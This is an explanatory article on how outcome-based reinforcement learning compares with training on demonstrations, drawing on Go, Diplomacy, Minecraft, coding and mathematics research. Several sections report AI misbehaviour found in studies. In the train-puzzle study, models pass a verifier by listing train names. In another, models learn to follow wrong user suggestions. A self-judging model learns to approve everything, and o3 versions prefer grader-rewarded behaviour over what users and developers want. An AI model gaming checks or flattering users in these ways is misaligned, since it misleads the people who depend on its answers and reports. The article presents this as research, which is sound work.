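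Some AI developers now explicitly ask models for readable code. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode, it told the model to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code, avoid needless complexity and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of tasks, compared with 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI doesn't report a score without the instruction, so it isn't clear how much the instruction affected Astra's score.

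METR compared five finished models rather than training methods, and all five had probably learned from demonstrations and preferences as well as tests. Its results still show what a reward based only on tests would miss, because about half of the changes that passed the automated grader were not good enough for the people who would have had to maintain them.

### Proofs that people rewrite

A proof can be correct and still explain very little. In two prominent cases from late 2026, researchers reworked an AI-found argument before publishing it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two long-standing assumptions, one about how quickly computers can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other about how quickly they can find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model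 produced the proof. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, she and Alman then simplified it and strengthened the result.

A month later, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In an account quoted in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the argument.

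Mathematicians also simplify proofs that people find, often for years after the first version appears. The two cases therefore don't show that a model's proofs are harder to read than a person's first draft of an equally difficult result. Testing that would require readers to compare the models' original arguments with human drafts without knowing which was which. Kirchner and colleagues' results for hurried readers of grade-school solutions may not carry over to proofs, because research mathematicians can spend weeks on an argument and may come to understand a difficult proof well enough to rewrite it readably.

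## Why do outcome-trained systems solve problems in unusual ways?

A model trained on pass/fail rewards doesn't have to imitate anyone's examples, so it can settle on any method that passes, including one that nobody would have demonstrated. The method may be a discovery, an arbitrary convention or a cheat.

When correct methods pass equally often, outcome training tends to favor whichever is already most common, but an unusual method that passes more often can overtake the ordinary one. Suppose a model uses the ordinary method 99% of the time and passes on 40% of those attempts, while an unusual method, which it uses 1% of the time, passes on 90%. With the multiplicative update rule, a step size of 0.1, and an advantage equal to the reward minus the average reward, the odds of the unusual method against the ordinary one grow by about 5% per update. After about 92 updates, the model uses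 the unusual method more often. A model that perfectly matched demonstrations with the same 99-to-1 split would keep using the unusual method 1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the unusual method appears among the rollouts every time. With eight rollouts per problem, it would usually not appear. A system is therefore more likely to find unusual solutions if it explores widely or never learned the usual ones.

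### Go with and without human games

Board games allow a clean comparison because the rules decide who has won, so a program can't win by exploiting a faulty checker. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how it learned in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and learned only from who won. The copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

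AlphaGo chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, using a network to select which moves to examine. The imitation network worked better in this role than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on wins concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo was first trained to imitate human players, but its search could still lead it away from their habits. In the second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move surprised professional commentators, and DeepMind put the chance that a human would choose it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move because its evaluation of the resulting positions outweighed what it had learned about which moves humans prefer.

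AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described a year later in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, used no human games. It started with random moves and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It searched ahead at each turn, and its network learned to predict both the eventual winner and the move that the search had chosen. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

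A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but was first trained on human games. It also kept some hand-designed inputs, so the human games were not the only difference.

For a closer comparison, DeepMind's researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games. It predicted about 54% of the moves in a collection of professional games, compared with about 49% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught network was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. The researchers suggested that it might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

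A gap of five percentage points is small for such a difference in strength. The self-taught network's first choice still matched the professional's about half the time, so much of what it learned was ordinary good Go. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later came to prefer some variations that people had not known. The order in which it learned was more unusual. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

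### Teaching the discoveries to grandmasters

Some of what a self-taught program knows can be passed on to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a successor to AlphaGo Zero that had learned chess from self-play. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior alternatives. Each pattern was a candidate for a chess concept, and they applied two filters:

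1. A concept had to be teachable. A weaker version of the network had to improve at positions involving the concept after training on a few examples of it.
2. A concept had to be new. The researchers kept those that fitted the internal activity from AlphaZero's own games better than the activity from human games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, then tried a new set, and all four did better on the second set. Four players are too few to measure the size of the gain, and some of it may have come from practice. The first filter also removed any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb.

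The grandmasters had to infer the concepts from examples of AlphaZero's moves, which the researchers had to choose, because AlphaZero provided no explanations. The moves in effect served as demonstrations, although AlphaZero itself had learned only from outcomes.

### When the other players are people

In chess and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. In two-player games like these, sound self-play algorithms approach a strategy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average to any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that this guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate, because there may be any number of conventions for cooperating and people use only a few of them.

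Suppose, for example, that two drivers each score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Self-play could settle on either side and score perfectly, but a program that had learned to keep right would score 0 on a British road. The reward is the same for either side, as it is for each method in the problem about Beth's cookies, but in driving the choice matters when other drivers already have a convention.

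Researchers have studied the problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers. Everyone moves at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack, so success depends on temporary alliances. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then improved a copy through self-play. Both beat the popular rule-based programs. But Bakhtin and colleagues recount that the self-play copy did better than the original only among other self-play agents, and did worse among agents that imitated people. A later program, DORA, used no human games. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, but played poorly in the full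 game with anyone other than copies of itself.

Starting DORA from human play improved its results among human-like agents. Even then, self-play moved it away from strategies that suit human partners. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept an anchor to human play in place throughout training. Each player $i$ in their algorithm maximizes

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

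Here $u_i$ is the expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ are the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates human games. After many rounds of planning, the solution approaches the same form as the optimum of outcome training with a KL penalty, but with human play as the reference. In that form, the probability of action $a$ is proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's average expected score.

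Suppose people choose one order 60% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the rare order is worth 0.05 more. With $\lambda=0.1$, the rare order goes from 1/60 to about 1/36 as likely as the common one. With $\lambda=0.01$, it becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the common one.

A large $\lambda$ therefore produces a plausible imitation of a person, while a small one lets the agent depart from custom when the gain is large enough. While planning, the agent draws a value of $\lambda$ for every player from a range to predict how people with different styles might move. It then chooses its own move using a low value. Imitation alone would not have been enough, because networks that copy human games tend to play worse than the people they copy, in chess and Go as well as Diplomacy.

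Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and all players were anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. A rating system that accounts for opponents' strength ranked them first and third.

The tournament tested complete agents, so it doesn't isolate what the anchor contributed. Earlier research that Bakhtin and colleagues cite comes closer to isolating this effect. Adding a similar penalty to a planning algorithm made it much stronger than pure imitation and at least as good at predicting human moves.

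Bakhtin and colleagues consider language the clearest example of a convention. Agents that learned to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. A language model learns English before outcome training begins, so it is more like the DORA agent that started from human play and then moved away from it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning, fits this description.

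### Passing without finding the rule

A game's rules define winning exactly, but a verifier for a language model often checks only part of what the model's developers want. The model can then learn to pass without doing the rest, which is called reward hacking. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), using puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

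When a model is asked for a rule that distinguishes eastbound trains from the others, correct rules can take many forms, so the obvious verifier applies the model's rule to the trains and checks whether the labels are correct. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, which gets every label right without identifying what those trains have in common.

The researchers detected such lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. Renaming breaks a list of the old names but not a rule about red cars. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names but failed with the new ones. The table shows results for some of the models on 1,000 puzzles, 250 of which were in the hardest tier. The accuracy figures for that tier come from the stricter check, which uses the new names.

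| Model | Outcome training for reasoning | Accuracy, hardest tier | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumed not | 2% | 0 |

In the study, only models with outcome training for reasoning used shortcuts. Lack of ability can't fully explain the cheating, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 nano solved about equally few of the hardest puzzles, but only GPT-5 nano resorted to lists. Some of the lists looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote one condition in the proper logical form, but it only named individual cars.

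This comparison is weaker evidence about training than it looks, because the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also hasn't published how it trained the GPT models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume how they were trained. Shortcut use also rose with the amount of reasoning. The same GPT-5 mini model used no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium effort and 83 at high effort. Outcome training doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Both the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 had it, and neither used a shortcut. Olmo 3.1, which continued the same kind of training for longer, used 13.

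A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model already trained on demonstrations and preferences, and trained two copies of it on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy was rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the verifier that renamed the trains.

In the first copy, scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250, after which the ordinary check's score kept rising and the stricter check's score leveled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The flaw in the verifier therefore caused the shortcuts, and fixing it prevented them.

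The experiment compares two verifiers and does not include a copy of the model trained on demonstrations. A model trained on demonstrations of sound rules would have no incentive to write lists, though it would learn to write them if its demonstrations contained them. The model improved in the intended way for the first half of its training before it switched to writing mostly lists, so a check early in training would have missed the problem.

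### Habits that accompany success

Some habits spread during outcome training even though no one meant to reward them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be anything researchers can score in a response, from a favorite word to a way of reasoning.

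Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, address the same question with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be the trait's score for a response, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If a response's score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

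$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

This is the selection part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it gain more probability than the rest.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the cookie problem and three pass. Two of the passing attempts and one of the failing attempts include a small table, so tables appear in 37.5% of attempts. An update multiplies the probability of each passing attempt by 1.2 and that of each failing attempt by 0.88. Tables then appear in (2 × 1.2 + 0.88)/8 = 41% of attempts. The calculation is the same whether the tables helped the model find the answer or just happened to appear in better attempts.

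Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from the user, such as "Another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Depending on the run, the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time.

The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. They compared how often a model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it versus when the user suggested a different wrong one. The models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. The equation closely matched how this habit grew.

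With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so agreeing with a user whose suggestion is right 50% of the time was a useful strategy for a weak model. Soubki and colleagues call any such trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't explicitly target it, which covers both useful shortcuts and habits that don't help. Their equation doesn't distinguish between them. It is an accounting identity that holds for any change in probabilities, including changes from demonstration training, and it can't be used to predict which traits will correlate with success.

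Under Van der Weij and colleagues' framework, training on more kinds of tasks with the same amount of computing power should favor strategies that work across all of them. As a rough illustration, 1,000 updates on one kind of task can reinforce a trick for that task 1,000 times. If those updates are spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, each trick can be reinforced only 10 times, while a general strategy can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

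Careful problem-solving is one general strategy. Another is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader is likely to reward and does that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A boat-racing program that circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example by deciding not to fake a test result because the grader might notice. Its behavior then looks exactly as intended.

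*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly predicts that enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however rare it is at the start. The variety needed roughly follows a power law, so each time the reasoning starts out ten times rarer, the required variety is multiplied by about the same constant.

Experiments on real models have produced conflicting results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of outcome training and taught each one that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later stages chose the rewarded behavior more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a version of the experiment on Olmo 3, before and after outcome training, that did not find the effect. OpenAI's training may have been longer or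 more varied, but nobody can say whether the variety of tasks explains the difference without testing it directly.

### The Jacobian counterexample

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous conjecture in algebra, was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, titled after his post, reports that he found the counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable 5.

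The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone locally, because nearby points always land in different places. The conjecture was that such a map could also be undone as a whole by another polynomial map.

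Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map that disproves this in three dimensions. It sends $(z_1,z_2,z_3)$ to a point with the coordinates

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+z_1z_2)^3z_3+z_2^2(1+z_1z_2)(4+3z_1z_2)\\
&z_2+3z_1(1+z_1z_2)^2z_3+3z_1z_2^2(4+3z_1z_2)\\
&2z_1-3z_1^2z_2-z_1^3z_3
\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ and $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. For the second point, $1+z_1z_2$ is $-\tfrac12$, so the first coordinate is $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$. The second is $-\tfrac{12}{8}+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0$, and the third is $2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$. A third point is sent there too, so the map has no inverse. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the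 example with a computer proof checker.

Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, was struck by how easy the example is to check and how hard it would be to find by brute force. For a map of degree seven, the determinant could have terms up to degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish to leave a constant. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Nothing in the formula itself shows why all the unwanted terms cancel.

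Mathematicians later worked out an explanation. In Tao's version, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same cubic. If the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, the two factors can still be told apart after a small change to the cubic, so the map can be undone locally.

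These polynomials have more than three coefficients, so the last step is to restrict them to a three-dimensional set. One such set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

A pass/fail reward could encourage counterexamples like this one, because a program can check them in moments. That doesn't show that outcome training produced it. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Fable with work that led to the map. Fable may also have drawn on its reading in algebraic geometry, and easy checking would help any search method, however the model was trained.

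Anthropic has not published the details of Fable's training, and nobody outside the company can give the same question to a copy that skipped outcome training. AlphaGo Zero supports a firmer conclusion because DeepMind described what it learned from and tested it against a network of the same design trained on human games.

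## Which behaviours need examples, and when do examples do harm?

AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying human games, but programs that play Diplomacy with people need some information about how people play. We can better predict whether a behavior requires examples by asking whether the model ever produces it unaided and whether it changes the chance of passing the check.

| Behavior | Does the model produce it unaided? | Can the checker see it? | What examples can add |
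|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool in an unfamiliar format | Almost never | Yes | A first success to reinforce |
| Backtracking from a dead end | Depends on the model | Indirectly, if it leads to more correct answers | A higher starting rate |
| A warm or formal tone | Often | No | A choice of tone |
| A convention shared with people, such as driving on the right | Sometimes | Only if people, or imitations of them, take part | The convention that people use |

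Outcome training can usually work without examples if the base model already produces the behaviour and the checker can detect it. Which behaviours need examples can change, because a stronger base model produces more behaviours and a better checker detects more of them.

### Waiting for a first success

Suppose a model gets a tool's format right once in 10,000 attempts. With eight rollouts per problem, only about one GRPO group in 1,250 contains a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. If a few examples raise the success rate to 5%, the model still fails most attempts, but about a third of the groups now contain a success that outcome training can reinforce.

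Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using a card game in which the model has to combine four cards to make 24. Their base model, the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker couldn't extract an answer. Every run that began directly with outcome training failed to improve, but runs that began with demonstrations succeeded. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without demonstrations, and Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model.

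A first success is much harder to reach by chance in a task with thousands of steps. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, using a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. This usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Collecting just one log while facing a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacked at random half the time would do this about once in $2^{60}$ (roughly $10^{18}$) tries. The main training run lasted about $1.4\times10^{10}$ frames.

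Baker and colleagues had 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing that didn't record which keys the players pressed. They paid players to record about 2,000 hours with key presses, trained a network to infer the actions from the images, and used it to label the online videos. An agent then learned to imitate the players. Finally, they trained the agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to the pickaxe. The result depended on what the agent had learned before this last stage.

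| Training before reinforcement learning | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| None | Earned almost no reward and never collected logs reliably |
| All the videos | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but didn't smelt iron |
| All the videos, then more training on the early game | Made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Human players with the same goal and the same 10 minutes managed these three things in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. The agent without examples failed even though it could earn rewards along the way, so partial credit doesn't help if the agent can't get the first item. Imitation alone was not enough either. Before any further training, the agent trained on all the videos made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

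DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, also began with human games. DeepMind (2019) reported in January that imitation alone produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. Copies of such agents then improved by playing one another, and by October DeepMind had an agent that ranked above 99.8% of active players. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the network also received a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which to construct buildings. AlphaStar therefore used human examples as a source of plans as well as a starting point. Because every agent began with imitation, AlphaStar's rank doesn't show how far self-play alone could have gone.

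Go is easier than Minecraft to learn without demonstrations. When two programs play random moves in Go, one of them still wins, so every game provides a reward. Programs that act randomly in Minecraft would fail to collect even one log, so they would get no reward to learn from.

### Teaching a habit with wrong answers

A model that can already write a valid answer may still lack the habits that lead to correct ones. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

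They gave two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the same outcome training. Both had similarly low scores at first, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. The researchers suspected that four habits made the difference:

- checking a result
- backtracking when an approach fails
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

GPT-4o-mini counted these habits in the models' reasoning. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose as it checked and backtracked more. Greater size didn't fully make up for the difference, since even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rarely backtracked.

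To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet use particular combinations of them to solve Countdown puzzles. They trained the models on 1,000 of these solutions and then repeated the outcome training. In a separate experiment, they used mathematical web text instead of the puzzles.

| What Llama trained on first | Result after outcome training |
|---|---|
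| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as the real examples | About 30% to 35% |
| Solutions showing all four habits | Matched or beat Qwen |
| Solutions showing all four habits, all with wrong answers | About the same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | About the same as Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the habits | Little improvement |

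The examples with wrong answers could not have taught Llama which answers were right, but they did show it how to search for a right one. The verifier then rewarded the searches that succeeded. The placeholder text shows that length alone didn't help. Mistakes in examples may still matter, because a solution with a wrong answer can contain mostly sound arithmetic and sensible changes of direction.

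Outcome training also strengthened some habits and weakened others. When the examples contained all four, Llama backtracked and checked more during training but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less. Each of the two weakened habits survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Qwen also stopped explaining its attempts. Early in training it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another without comment. Unlike the search, the comments apparently didn't help it pass.

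The experiments used one kind of puzzle and two small models, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to need other habits. Yu and colleagues' experiment with expert traces suggests that even fewer examples can be enough, since two or eight kept a model writing out its reasoning. But examples can also remove useful habits, as when Qwen, after training on empty reasoning, stopped exploring the behaviours that had made it successful.

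### When the checker can't see the behavior

If the tone of an answer never affects the pass/fail verdict, more rollouts won't settle it, but a few examples can. The best-known early case is *LIMA* (2023), which used 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Chu and colleagues cite it for the idea that demonstration training is a "format teacher", which changes how a model responds while relying on abilities from pretraining.

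Researchers still use LIMA this way. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) needed a Norwegian base model to answer questions instead of continuing them. One pass through LIMA's English examples, which took only 31 training steps, was enough to prepare it for reinforcement learning in Norwegian.

Admitting ignorance is another behavior that a pass/fail reward can't encourage. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right is the better choice. A graded reward can change this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $c$ and an admission of ignorance earns 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ should then answer only if

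$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=1$, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With $c=0$, which is the pass/fail reward, it should always guess.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports how many factual questions models left unanswered. The question sets differ between rows of the table, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

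| Model family | Ordinary chat version | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces | Trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | not tested | 81 |

Demonstrations reduced abstention as much as reinforcement learning did in the smaller Qwen model, and nearly as much in the larger one. R1 rarely declined to answer, and models that copied it seem to have learned the same habit. So examples can teach a model to abstain only if the person or model that wrote them sometimes abstained. Models that answered more often didn't always know more. On questions that the compared models all attempted, accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly for Qwen but rose from 27.5% to 34.6% for DeepSeek. Tu and colleagues recommend rewarding appropriate abstention separately from correctness.

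Another option is to give the checker more to look at. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, did this for instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". One model turns each instruction into a checklist, and another judges each item. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of items that the response satisfies:

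$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of items and $\rho_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts item $k$ and 0 otherwise. A response that meets two of the three requirements about Paris gets a reward of 2/3, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it 0.

Averaging also reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes. The variance of a single yes/no verdict can be as high as 1/4. If the errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average over $K$ items is at most $1/(4K)$, or 1/24 for six items. However, a response that fails one of six requirements still scores 5/6, even though the user may have no use for it.

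Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere and tested it on IFEval, an instruction-following test. It scored 73.9 before training, 84.2 after reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter judge, and 81.9 after training on demonstrations from a 120-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning did slightly better without any examples of good responses. The starting model already satisfied most instructions, so reinforcement learning had many successful responses to reinforce.

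The checklist's advantage over a single overall verdict depended on the judge. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, the checklist scored 84.2 and the single verdict scored 80.8. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the single verdict was slightly ahead, at 85.6 to 85.0. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge produced no improvement.

The model did worse when it judged itself during training. It learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1 within 400 steps. Extra training on correctly labeled judgments and a penalty on overly generous approvals prevented this, but the score rose only to 77.0. A graded reward can replace examples only if the judge can tell good responses from bad ones and the model can't easily change the judge's standards.

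### Forgetting what the examples don't cover

Dash and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics, although none of the training prompts contained any.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| Demonstrations from the 120-billion-parameter model | 83.6 | 31.8 |
| Checklist rewards, 20-billion-parameter judge | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Rule-based checker | 87.8 | 36.8 |

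The model solved about 20 fewer MATH-500 problems than before when trained on demonstrations of following instructions, and about 10 more when trained with checklist rewards. Training with the rule-based checker, the closest of these methods to ordinary outcome training, left its mathematics almost unchanged. The evidence that reinforcement learning avoids the loss is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves unrelated skills. The comparison covers only one starting model and one source of demonstrations.

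Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for this kind of forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained models either on demonstrations or with GRPO, using the same prompts for both. GRPO used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal skill on the new task.

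Training with GRPO hardly changed performance on unrelated tests. Models trained on demonstrations could reach similar skill on the new task, but their performance on unrelated tests fell substantially. The loss was greatest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp decline in other abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model's outputs had moved on the new task alone:

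$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model afterwards. A curve based on this number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a simpler experiment with small networks. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58% in the small networks.

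The cookie problem shows why correct demonstrations can move a model far from its starting point. The starting model uses the per-batch method only 1% of the time. The distances below are reverse KL divergences, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, as in the theory behind RL's Razor.

| Model after training | Distance from the starting model |
|---|---|
| All three methods in their original proportions, no failures | 0.78 |
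| Always the dozens method | 1.20 |
| Always the per-batch method | 4.61 |

All three models solve the problem every time. A teacher who always uses the per-batch method would move the model about six times as far as necessary. Outcome training would be unlikely to move the model that far, because it reinforces methods the model already uses.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training finds the fully correct policy closest to the starting model, which in this example is at a distance of 0.78. This is hard to reconcile with the winner-take-all results for ordinary gradient ascent, which would move the model towards the dozens method, at a distance of 1.20. But both distances are much smaller than 4.61, so outcome training can preserve unrelated skills while still reducing the variety of solutions to the problems the model trains on.

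The small-network experiment is the strongest evidence that the choice of examples matters more than the training method. The networks had to label images of handwritten digits, and any even digit was a correct label for an even digit, just as any odd digit was for an odd one. Demonstrations with arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead used the correct labels they calculated would change the network's outputs least, demonstrations caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Demonstrations from a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

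Another experiment tested whether GRPO preserves old skills because the model learns from its own attempts or because mistakes are penalized. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that used outside examples but also penalized wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary demonstration training. These results contradict an earlier paper's claim that the penalties were responsible.

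Outcome training also leaves more of a network's weights unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models and found that 36% to 92% of the stored weights stayed the same after outcome training, compared with 0.6% to 19% after demonstrations. Much of this difference comes from rounding, which weakens it as an explanation for forgetting. Computers often store weights with limited precision, so very small updates disappear. When Shenfeld and colleagues used higher precision, almost every weight changed and the model performed just as well. Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates the pattern, but they find that outcome training consistently favours certain parts of the network.

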